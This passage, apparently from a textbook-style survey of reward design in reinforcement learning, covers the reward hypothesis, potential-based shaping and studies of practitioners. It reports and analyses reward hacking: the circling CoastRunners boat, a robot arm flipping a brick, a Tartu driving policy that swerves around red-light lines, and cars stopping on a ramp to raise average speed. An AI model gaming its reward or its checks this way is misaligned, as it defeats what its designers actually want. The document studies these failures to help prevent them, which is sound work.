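Theorists disagree about how much of this trouble is unavoidable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, in the worst case, an algorithm that can question the expert needs as many demonstrations as one that can only watch. Foster and colleagues defend cloning more directly by proving that the gap between copy and expert can grow in proportion to T instead of T² if training uses the logarithmic loss. This loss penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Their result also requires an expert that always acts the same way in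 the same state, one set of weights for all time steps, and a network that can represent the expert's policy exactly. In their experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, longer episodes didn't widen the gap after they rescaled the rewards for length.

That favors behavior cloning, but a physical robot may not meet the conditions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that a policy that is accurate on the expert's data is guaranteed to match the expert only near the expert's path. In continuous control, a few large errors can make the system unstable, no matter how accurate the policy is on the rest of the data.

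An agent that learns from a reward doesn't need an expert to imitate and isn't limited to an expert's level of performance. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved".

### What one number can express

This advice assumes that a number can express what the designer wants. Richard Sutton stated the assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

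Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes, and a reward captures the goal if it ranks agents in the same order as the preferences do. A suitable reward that depends only on the current state and action exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

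- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
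- Temporal γ-indifference: roughly, delaying two outcomes by one step shrinks the difference between them by the discount factor γ.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty.

Some simple goals fall outside these limits. The lecture slides *Reward* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025) give the example "always go in the same direction", from a 2021 paper by Abel, Dabney and colleagues. An agent on a ring of four cells can move clockwise or anticlockwise, and the designer would accept only a policy that always moves clockwise or one that always moves anticlockwise. If a reward made both policies optimal, both moves would have to be optimal in every cell, because each policy passes through every cell. A policy that moves clockwise in one cell and anticlockwise in the next would then also be optimal, although it just goes back and forth. No reward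 based only on the current cell and move can therefore make both acceptable policies optimal and rule this one out.

A defender of the hypothesis can fairly reply that the state should include the agent's first move. A reward of 1 for repeating that move then expresses the goal. The example shows that a reward may require memory, which the designer has to think of providing.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, raise a more philosophical objection. Completeness requires the designer to rank every pair of outcomes, but some values may have no common measure. Their examples are happiness and justice, and a walk on the beach and breakfast. They also object that independence rules out some attitudes to risk, and cite the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10%, $1 million with probability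 89% and nothing with probability 1%. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If v is the value of each amount in millions, the first choice requires

0.11 v(1) > 0.10 v(5) + 0.01 v(0)

and the second requires the opposite. No agent that maximises an expected value can make both choices.

The case for Sutton's side is still strong. Abel and colleagues say the hypothesis doesn't really deserve to be called a dogma, and they credit it with starting the research that produced many of the field's best-known algorithms. An agent also has to act at every step, so a designer who can't compare two values still has to build a machine that sometimes chooses between them. A reward at least makes the trade-off explicit. In 2021 Sutton, David Silver and two other colleagues went further and proposed that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation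 of reward.

For a walking robot, the five axioms exclude little that anyone would want. The practical difficulty is finding a suitable reward, since a proof that one exists doesn't supply it. For environments with a finite number of states, Abel, Dabney and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that either produces a suitable reward or determines that none exists. But the algorithm needs a description of the task as input, such as a list of all acceptable policies, and nobody can write that list for a humanoid.

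### Sparse and shaped rewards

The reward that best matches the designer's goal is often the simplest. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes AlphaGo's reward, which was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move. A reward like this, which arrives only when the agent succeeds or fails, is sparse. It depends only on the outcome the designer cares about, but an agent that never succeeds by chance has nothing to learn from.

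The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which adds points for partial progress. For the video game Dota 2, OpenAI's researchers combined many signals from the game, using weights that experts on the game chose. When they trained an agent on wins and losses alone, it learned about ten times more slowly and temporarily stopped improving partway through training.

The added points can change which behaviour is best. Abel and Herrmann illustrate this with chess, where a designer might add 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen to the usual +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A quick checkmate without captures earns 1. A slow win that first takes eight pawns, two bishops and the queen earns 2.7, so the agent can earn more by delaying the win. Even a loss after taking all these pieces earns 0.7, which is more than a draw without captures.

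Mathewson recounts that Sony's researchers had a similar problem with their agent for the racing game Gran Turismo. They rewarded progress around the track, and the agent learned to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a collision by overtaking. They had to add a separate reward for overtaking.

The classic case is a simulated bicycle that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described in 1998. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), they rewarded the agent for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect that reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. Circling produces a net gain whenever the agent earns more for moving closer than it loses for moving away. Suppose the bicycle gets one point for each metre closer to the goal and loses nothing for each metre further away. A circle 20 metres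 across then earns 20 points a lap. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points once, which circling exceeds after 50 laps.

### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which gives every state a fixed number, such as minus the distance to the goal. On each move from state s to state s′, the agent receives its original reward plus

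F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting them as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ...

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After T steps, only the two ends of the sum remain:

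γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the task ends, the designer sets Φ to zero in every final state, and the first term is zero again. In both cases

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change the state it starts in, so the shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy from that state. The extra rewards therefore don't change which policy is best. The same is true from any state, so the optimal action values become q∗(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the order of the actions doesn't change.

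If the bicycle starts 100 metres from its goal, with γ = 0.99 and Φ equal to minus the distance, it earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 extra point for every step it stands still. With discounting, these add up to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points. The extra rewards also add up to 100 if it takes any route to the goal, where Φ is zero, or if it rides in circles forever. These policies therefore differ only in the original reward for arriving.

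A good potential can make learning much easier. In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the values of the cells under the best policy are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the designer uses these values as the potential, every move to the right earns exactly 0, including the last, where the reward of 1 for leaving cancels the loss of potential. Moves to the left earn −0.081, −0.171 and −0.19 from cells 1, 2 and 3. The agent can then learn which moves are good from their immediate rewards, without first having to propagate value back from the exit.

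Nobody knows the true values in advance, so Φ is a guess, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a guess will speed up learning. If a wall stands between a robot and its goal, a potential based on straight-line distance will at first draw the robot to the wall. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for Q-learning with a table, this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting the value estimates at Φ(s) instead of zero, as long as the agent picks actions by comparing their estimates. A bad potential therefore gives the agent bad initial estimates, which it has to correct.

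The proof also depends on details that are easy to get wrong. Bahrpeyma notes that a nonzero potential in a final state can change which policy is best, because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) then depends on where and when the episode ends. The potential must also stay fixed during training or change in a carefully matched way. Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that, with neural networks, adding a constant to the whole potential can noticeably change how well shaping works, even though it shouldn't affect which policy is best.

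The theorem preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward is a poor statement of the goal. Many shaped rewards don't come from a difference of potentials, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The Humanoid's 5 points for staying upright are one example.

### Reward design in practice

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two American research universities who had all designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their most recent reward by trial and error, usually by training an agent, watching what it did and changing the formula.

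*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites the same survey for the claim that 89% of practitioners consider their rewards suboptimal. The survey instead asked whether practitioners had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and all but 4 of the 24 respondents (about 83%) said they had. The higher figure may come from counting answers instead of people, since respondents could choose more than one answer and 31 of the 35 answers described a problem. Seven people reported that their agent had exploited a loophole in the reward.

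Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward function that works with one algorithm works with another. Their task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again at random. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

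In one study, researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores during training. They then repeated this with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.99. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function gave 0.1 points when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 episodes, agents trained on it averaged about 94,300 steps without hunger with the lower discount factor, but only about 12,600 with the higher one.

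Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 rewards that people had written for the task, the correlation between the rankings under PPO and under a version of DQN was −0.04. The highest correlation, between PPO and another actor-critic method, was 0.25. A reward can therefore be overfitted, meaning that it works well with the algorithm and settings used to develop it but with few others. Overfitting also makes it harder to compare algorithms fairly. If researchers tune a reward with PPO and then use it to compare PPO with SAC, the tuning gives PPO an unfair advantage.

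In a third study, 30 people with experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, had an hour to train the best agent they could for the same task. They could choose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. All but one shaped the reward, even though every available algorithm could learn from the plain score. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final rewards had the right optimal policy. This fell to 47% when they were as far apart as possible, so more than half of the participants had failed to specify a very simple task.

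Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it, meaning that another reward they had tried did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. That criterion is rather easy to meet, since one algorithm is enough. The failure to specify the task seems to me more serious.

The participants' comments suggest a cause. Most of them (83%) chose a number to match how good they thought each condition was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, which they considered tolerable. This reward has the same flaw as the Humanoid's reward for standing still. The best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, because 0.3 on every step adds up to more than the agent can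 expect from a risky walk to the food.

All of this evidence comes from one small grid. Real projects allow more than an hour to design a reward, but they also have far more than four numbers to get wrong. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as the true measure of success and once as a training aid that researchers may tune for each algorithm.

### Tests instead of weights

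*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) replaces the reward formula and its hand-chosen weights with two kinds of test, both of which apply to a whole attempt instead of a single step. Pass-fail tests define success, and indicative tests measure how well the agent is doing so that it has something to learn from before it succeeds.

One of their tasks is a simulated two-legged walker that has to run. The standard reward combines three scores, for standing height, upright posture and speed:

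reward = (3 × height + posture) / 4 × (5 × speed + 1) / 6

The weights are hard to justify, and the agent's behavior doesn't reliably reflect them. An agent trained with SAC on this reward ran upright but too low, even though height has three times the weight of posture. The pass-fail tests instead set a threshold for each measure. For example, the torso has to be more than 1.2 units high, and the cosine of its angle has to be at least 0.9.

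SAC still needs a reward for every step, so the method learns one by comparing pairs of attempts. The attempt that passes more tests is better. If both pass the same number, the method compares them on the hardest test first, the one past attempts have failed most often. If they are still tied, it uses the indicative tests, starting with the measure that has improved least. A network learns to give the better attempt a higher return, and a second network divides that return among the steps. Other methods similarly learn a reward from people's comparisons, but here a program makes them.

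In tests on simulated robots, Yu and colleagues' method matched or beat SAC with the standard reward. Their running walker was as fast as one trained on the standard reward and also met the height and posture requirements. However, the agent improves more slowly at first, because it has to learn the reward as well as the policy, and its height, posture and speed vary more from moment to moment. With PPO in place of SAC, the method did about as well as the standard reward on some tasks and much worse on others.

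The designer still has to decide what to measure and where to set the thresholds. In these experiments, Yu and colleagues used only measurements that the standard rewards already contained, so others had already done the hard work of choosing them. A requirement without a test has no effect on training. To get a steadier walker, for instance, they suggest adding a test for how much its height varies.

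## How agents exploit a misstated reward

A reward that omits something or measures the wrong thing can teach an agent to score well without doing what its designer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. The agent doesn't need to be clever to do this, because Q-learning and PPO use only the reward to evaluate behavior. A high score from a loophole therefore has the same effect on the policy as a high score from doing the intended task.

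Training also makes agents more likely to exploit loopholes in the reward. The algorithm tries many behaviours and makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. Some score highly because they do the job well, and others because the reward is higher than their performance warrants. The more behaviours the algorithm compares, the more likely it is that the highest-scoring one is overrated.

### A race that isn't worth finishing

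Suppose a boat can finish a race at step 60 for a prize of 50, or circle forever among some targets that pay 3 at the end of every 5 steps. With γ = 0.99, and each reward shrunk by 1% for every step up to its arrival, the returns are:

finishing: 0.99⁶⁰ × 50 ≈ 27

circling: 3 × (0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + ...) = 3 × 0.99⁵ / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 58

The earlier formula for the return does not discount the first step, so using it would raise both figures by 1% and leave the comparison unchanged. Circling is worth more than twice as much as finishing, and the prize would have to exceed 58.2 / 0.547, or about 106, for finishing to be worth more.

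Changing the discount factor wouldn't help. Lowering it shrinks the distant prize more than the first few laps, and raising it makes the endless later laps count for more. Even at the most favourable value, about 0.983, the prize would have to be about 94 for finishing to be worth more than circling. A time limit of 60 steps would work, but only narrowly, since the boat would have time for 12 laps, worth about 26, against 27 for finishing.

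OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the real case behind this example. In the game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course, but they earn points for hitting targets along the way, not directly for making progress. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. Their agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't derived from a potential function. The reward for the bicycle that rode in circles had the same flaw.

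A few months later, Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gave a simulated robot arm 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone, because random movements almost never stack bricks, so they added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and lifting it. One version of the lifting reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of picking it up. According to Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, the point was on the bottom face, which rises when the brick tips over.

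Another of their rewards had the same problem as the boat's. The arm didn't stack the brick, because it would lose the reward for holding it before the reward for stacking began. A reward for stacking alone was enough once Popov and colleagues started episodes at random points along a successful attempt, so that the arm often began close to the goal.

### Self-play driving in Tartu

These are old cases with simple rewards. A recent one comes from the University of Tartu in Estonia, where Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of the city with 436 km of lanes. They eventually want to run such a policy on a real car. In self-play, one policy drives many vehicles at once, here up to 32 in each small area, so it learns in traffic made up of copies of itself. The reward has eight terms:

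| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the next waypoint on the route | +0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle | down to −1 × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s) |
| Hitting the road border | down to −1 × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s) |
| Crossing a stop line while the light is red | down to −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s² | down to −0.01 per step |
| Position relative to the lane centre | small reward or penalty per step |
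| Angle relative to the road | small reward or penalty per step |
| Moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 per step |

Most of the reward weights vary randomly between vehicles, and the policy receives them as inputs. Some simulated drivers therefore put avoiding collisions above all else, while others do little to avoid them. For the tests, Sisask and colleagues set every weight to its maximum.

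Two networks were each trained with PPO for 8 to 10 days on a single graphics card. The faster one, a Deep Sets model, trained on the equivalent of 630 years of driving, and the other, a Transformer, trained on 57 years. At ten decisions a second, 630 years is about 200 billion environment steps.

They then tested both in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator with its own maps and rules. On its standard test routes, the Transformer had a driving score of 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system. The Transformer had learned to avoid what the reward penalized most, with only 15 vehicle collisions and one pedestrian collision across three sets of routes, but it constantly broke traffic rules.

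Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the policy's red-light violations by hand. In about 84% of them, the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line. In training, a car is at fault if it touches the line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but isn't fully inside the intersection when the light turns red. Sisask and colleagues think this difference explains these violations, in which case the policy was following the rule it had learned.

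The other 16% were reward hacking. In the training simulator, a red light is a coloured line that crosses the lane entering the intersection but not the oncoming lane. The policy learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, drive around the end of the line and continue through the red light. This avoided the penalty for crossing the line, which was as large as the reward for four waypoints, and got the car to the next waypoint sooner than waiting would have.

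The reward has no term for stop signs. The map of Tartu doesn't distinguish them from yield signs, which are much more common there, so Sisask and colleagues treated them all as yield signs. They watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% there was no other vehicle to give way to. In 24% the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign, and in the remaining 14% it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

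Another experiment suggests that the policy ignores the signs altogether. In 63 scenarios, two cars approached a junction on a collision course, one on the main road and one behind a stop line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time, even though it had priority. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scenario.

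The three faults have different remedies. To fix the mismatch, the training and test rules must agree, and the driving may be acceptable as it is. The missing incentive requires a new reward term, which can be hard to write. For example, Sisask and colleagues have yet to find a general way for a program to decide whether a car yielded at a line. For the hack, they propose an extra penalty for driving through an intersection on red, whichever lane the car uses. Counting all 110 red-light violations as reward hacking would have overstated the amount of hacking about sixfold.

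The reward alone doesn't explain the hack. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights and their penalty in much the same way, but it ran very few red lights.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Sisask and colleagues can close the gap beside the stop line, but there may be other loopholes. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a designer can rule them all out. They call the reward used in training the proxy, and the measure of what the designer wants the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if some policy A has a higher expected return than some policy B on the proxy but a lower one on the true reward. If no such policies exist, raising the expected return on the proxy can never lower the expected return on the true reward.

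In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the robot gets more reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. The owner would prefer the two rooms, so this proxy is hackable. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher on it and lower on the true reward than another set.

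That second result depends on the robot making fixed choices. If it can also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. For example, cleaning only the attic with probability 0.6 scores higher on the proxy than always cleaning only the kitchen (0.6 to 0), but lower on the true reward (0.6 to 1).

A proxy reward is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with a finite number of states and actions where the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return.

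The proof is simplest for policies that may pick a plan at random at the start and stick to it. If the pair is unhackable, one policy is best on both rewards and another is worst on both. We can rescale the rewards so that the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0. A policy that picks one of these two with equal probability then scores 0.5 on both. If some other policy scored 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward, it would score higher than the 50-50 mixture on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the pair would be hackable. To avoid this, every policy must have the same score on both scales, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

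It doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. But with a finite list of policies, there is always a nontrivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. This exception is of little use for PPO and SAC because they search a continuous range of stochastic policies.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if they disagree only about behaviour that training would never produce. For example, a dishwashing reward would give a low score to a robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes. That disagreement makes the reward hackable, but it isn't a practical concern. A hackable reward also won't necessarily be hacked.

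Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to practice. Given a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Laidlaw's definition fits the boat race well if ordinary human play is the reference, since a player who gets further around the course also tends to hit more targets.

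### Why performance rises and then falls

A bad proxy reward often works at first. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose, for example, that a household robot divides its time between washing up, which is worth 2 an hour to its owner, and vacuuming, which is worth 1. The proxy instead assigns 1 an hour to washing up and 3 to vacuuming. At the start, the robot spends 10% of its time on each task and idles for the rest.

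| Stage of training | Washing up | Vacuuming | Proxy per hour | True value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| No idle time left | 30% | 70% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

At first, the robot can raise the proxy by idling less. It spends more time on both chores, with vacuuming time growing three times as fast as washing-up time, and the owner benefits. Once there is no idle time left, the robot can raise the proxy only by taking time away from washing up, so the true value falls. In general, the available policies form a shape with flat sides, and training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side. The policy must then move along that side, which may take it away from what the designer wants. This is more likely the more the two rewards differ.

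Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this pattern is in small, randomly generated environments, such as grids and trees, using proxies that blended the true reward with an unrelated one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable by the strict definition, but most of these did not cause such a fall.

They also derived a rule for stopping training before any decline can start. It worked every time, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs an upper limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward, which a designer may not know.

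### More capable agents

In the household example, a robot that learned too poorly to use up its idle time would never have reached the harmful stage. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether stronger agents do more harm with a bad reward. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They distinguish three kinds of misstatement:

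- Misweighting: the reward contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for acceleration.
- Ontological error: the reward measures a different quantity that is supposed to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- Wrong scope: the reward measures the right quantity in only some of the places or times that matter, such as traffic speed on highways but not on local streets.

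For each of the nine rewards, they trained networks of different sizes. Larger networks generally earned a higher proxy reward, but in five cases the true reward fell as the networks grew. Those five included one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four with an ontological error, and the only one with the wrong scope. In four of the five, the fall was sudden.

One of the sudden falls in true reward involved self-driving cars joining a highway from a ramp. The proxy reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the true goal was a short average commute. Cars controlled by small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, but those controlled by larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there.

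When the reward is average speed, a car can earn more by stopping on the ramp than by merging. Suppose 19 cars on the highway slow from 30 to 27 metres per second when a twentieth merges at 25. The average speed is then 26.9. If the twentieth car stops on the ramp instead, the other 19 continue at 30 and the average is 28.5, even though the stopped car's speed is zero and its passengers never reach their destination.

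Hacking occurred even though, in most cases, attempts that scored higher on the proxy also scored higher on the true reward. Testing small networks therefore did little to reveal how larger ones would behave. Pan and colleagues tried to detect hacking automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

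Pan and colleagues wrote these rewards to be wrong, so five failures out of nine can't be used to estimate how often ordinary projects fail. One of the five is also debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk further, which counted as a failure only because the true reward was the cost of treatment. The traffic results are more convincing, since an engineer could easily choose average speed as the reward in good faith.

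### Poor exploration and ordinary bugs

Many practitioners would say that all this gives reward hacking too much attention. Irpan, who was working on robot learning at the time, wrote that "reward hacking is the exception" and that agents much more often settle into a poor habit because they explore badly. One of his examples is a simulated two-legged runner that learned to move forward on its back. Other failures are programming errors. For instance, some of Pan and colleagues' agents survived without shooting because they found a bug in the Atari game that kept their plane from moving. The flipped brick resulted from a measurement error that Popov and colleagues discovered while they were still designing the reward.

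*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a check that can help separate these cases. The designer takes the unwanted behaviour, changes it just enough to make it acceptable and compares the two returns. The runner on its back would presumably get a higher return on its feet, because it is rewarded for speed, so better exploration should fix the problem. The boat would get a lower return by finishing the race, and better exploration would only help it find the lagoon sooner. Irpan may well be right about which failure was more common in 2018, but better learning algorithms don't remove the boat's kind of failure.

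Testing catches some loopholes. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes. They think this is because designers watched their agents and adjusted the reward whenever something went badly wrong. All eight teams that described their process worked this way.

However, the rewards were still seriously wrong. For nine of them, Knox and colleagues could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. This can easily happen when a reward gives points for progress. If a car gets 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a collision, it scores 400 points by crashing after 500 metres and none by staying parked.

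Under the other two rewards, staying parked scored higher than a certain crash, but driving still scored higher than staying parked when the risk of a crash was far too high. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even the strictest of the nine would score driving above staying parked at a crash rate about 2,000 times that of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. There is also a practical reason for leniency, because an agent penalised heavily for every collision early in training may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the agent improves.

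Watching an agent reveals only the loopholes it has already found, not what the reward would favour in a more capable agent or on a different road. In Booth and colleagues' study, most participants who had to specify the harder version of a very simple task got it wrong, even though they could train agents and watch the results. The Tartu researchers did catch their policy driving around the red line, but they used a separate simulator with its own traffic rules and went through the violations one at a time.

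Better checks on a reward can help before training starts. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. All 11 saw pairs of video clips and were told which clip an expert preferred and what return their current weights gave each one. Six also received a score from −1 to 1 for how well their reward agreed with the expert overall. Agents trained on these six rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five.

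With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. One complete success and four complete failures would produce the same 20% and standard error. Even with the score, more than a third of landings missed the pad, and participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without the score.

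## Rewards learned from people or written by language models

The people who tuned the Lunar Lander reward had trouble choosing eight weights, even when they could see an expert's preferences. A program can instead infer a reward from an expert's behaviour or learn it from people's judgements of what the agent does, and a language model can write one as code.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

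Behaviour cloning copies an expert's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain those actions, then trains a policy on that reward. The reward can still be useful when the setting changes. A driver's exact turns are no help in another city, but a preference for short, quiet routes still applies. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal.

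An expert's behaviour is usually consistent with infinitely many reward functions. As *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the expert's, and multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. The expert may also never face a choice that would tell two quite different rewards apart.

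For example, suppose an expert in the three-cell corridor always moves right and leaves through the exit. One reward that explains this gives 1 for using that exit. Another subtracts 1 for every step until the agent leaves by any exit. Suppose someone then opens a second door at the left end, next to cell 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent in cell 1 that learned the second reward leaves by the new door, for a return of −1 instead of −2.71. An agent that learned the first reward still walks right, because the right-hand exit gives a return of 0.81 and the new door gives 0.

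More recordings from the original corridor wouldn't determine the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that recordings from sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can determine it up to a constant. The result applies to experts that give up some reward to act more randomly, as a policy trained with SAC does.

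Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, makes a related assumption. It treats the expert's choices as partly random, with the probability of a trajectory proportional to e^R, where R is the trajectory's total reward. If one route has a total reward of 2 and the only alternative has 1, the expert should take the better one 73% of the time. A constant reward would predict an even split, so seeing a driver take one route 73 times out of 100 rules it out.

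Real people may not behave as the standard models assume. A driver who hasn't heard about a new bridge will appear to dislike it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the relationship between preferences and behaviour as practically impossible to capture fully in a simple model. It derives how far an expert may depart from the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong.

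The method can still work well when there are many demonstrations. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied it to route recommendation, with hundreds of millions of states and recorded trips, and improved route quality by 16–24%.

### Examples of the finished result

People can sometimes show a result more easily than the behaviour that leads to it. For example, a user can photograph a properly laid table, and a classifier can learn to tell such images from others. The classifier's estimated probability of success then serves as the reward.

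*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) shows how a reward based on a learned classifier can fail. A robot arm had to push a green object onto a red marker. It learned to move in a way that wasn't in the classifier's training data, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the object wasn't on the marker.

The remedy was to keep retraining the classifier, with the user's images as successes and images from the robot's own attempts as failures. If the classifier mistakes a strange arm position for success, images of that position soon become examples of failure. This version needed thousands of success images, so Singh and his collaborators had the robot occasionally show the user an image and ask whether the task was complete. With about 80 initial images and 25–75 questions, a physical robot took one to four hours to learn tasks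 such as draping a cloth over a box.

### Learning from comparisons

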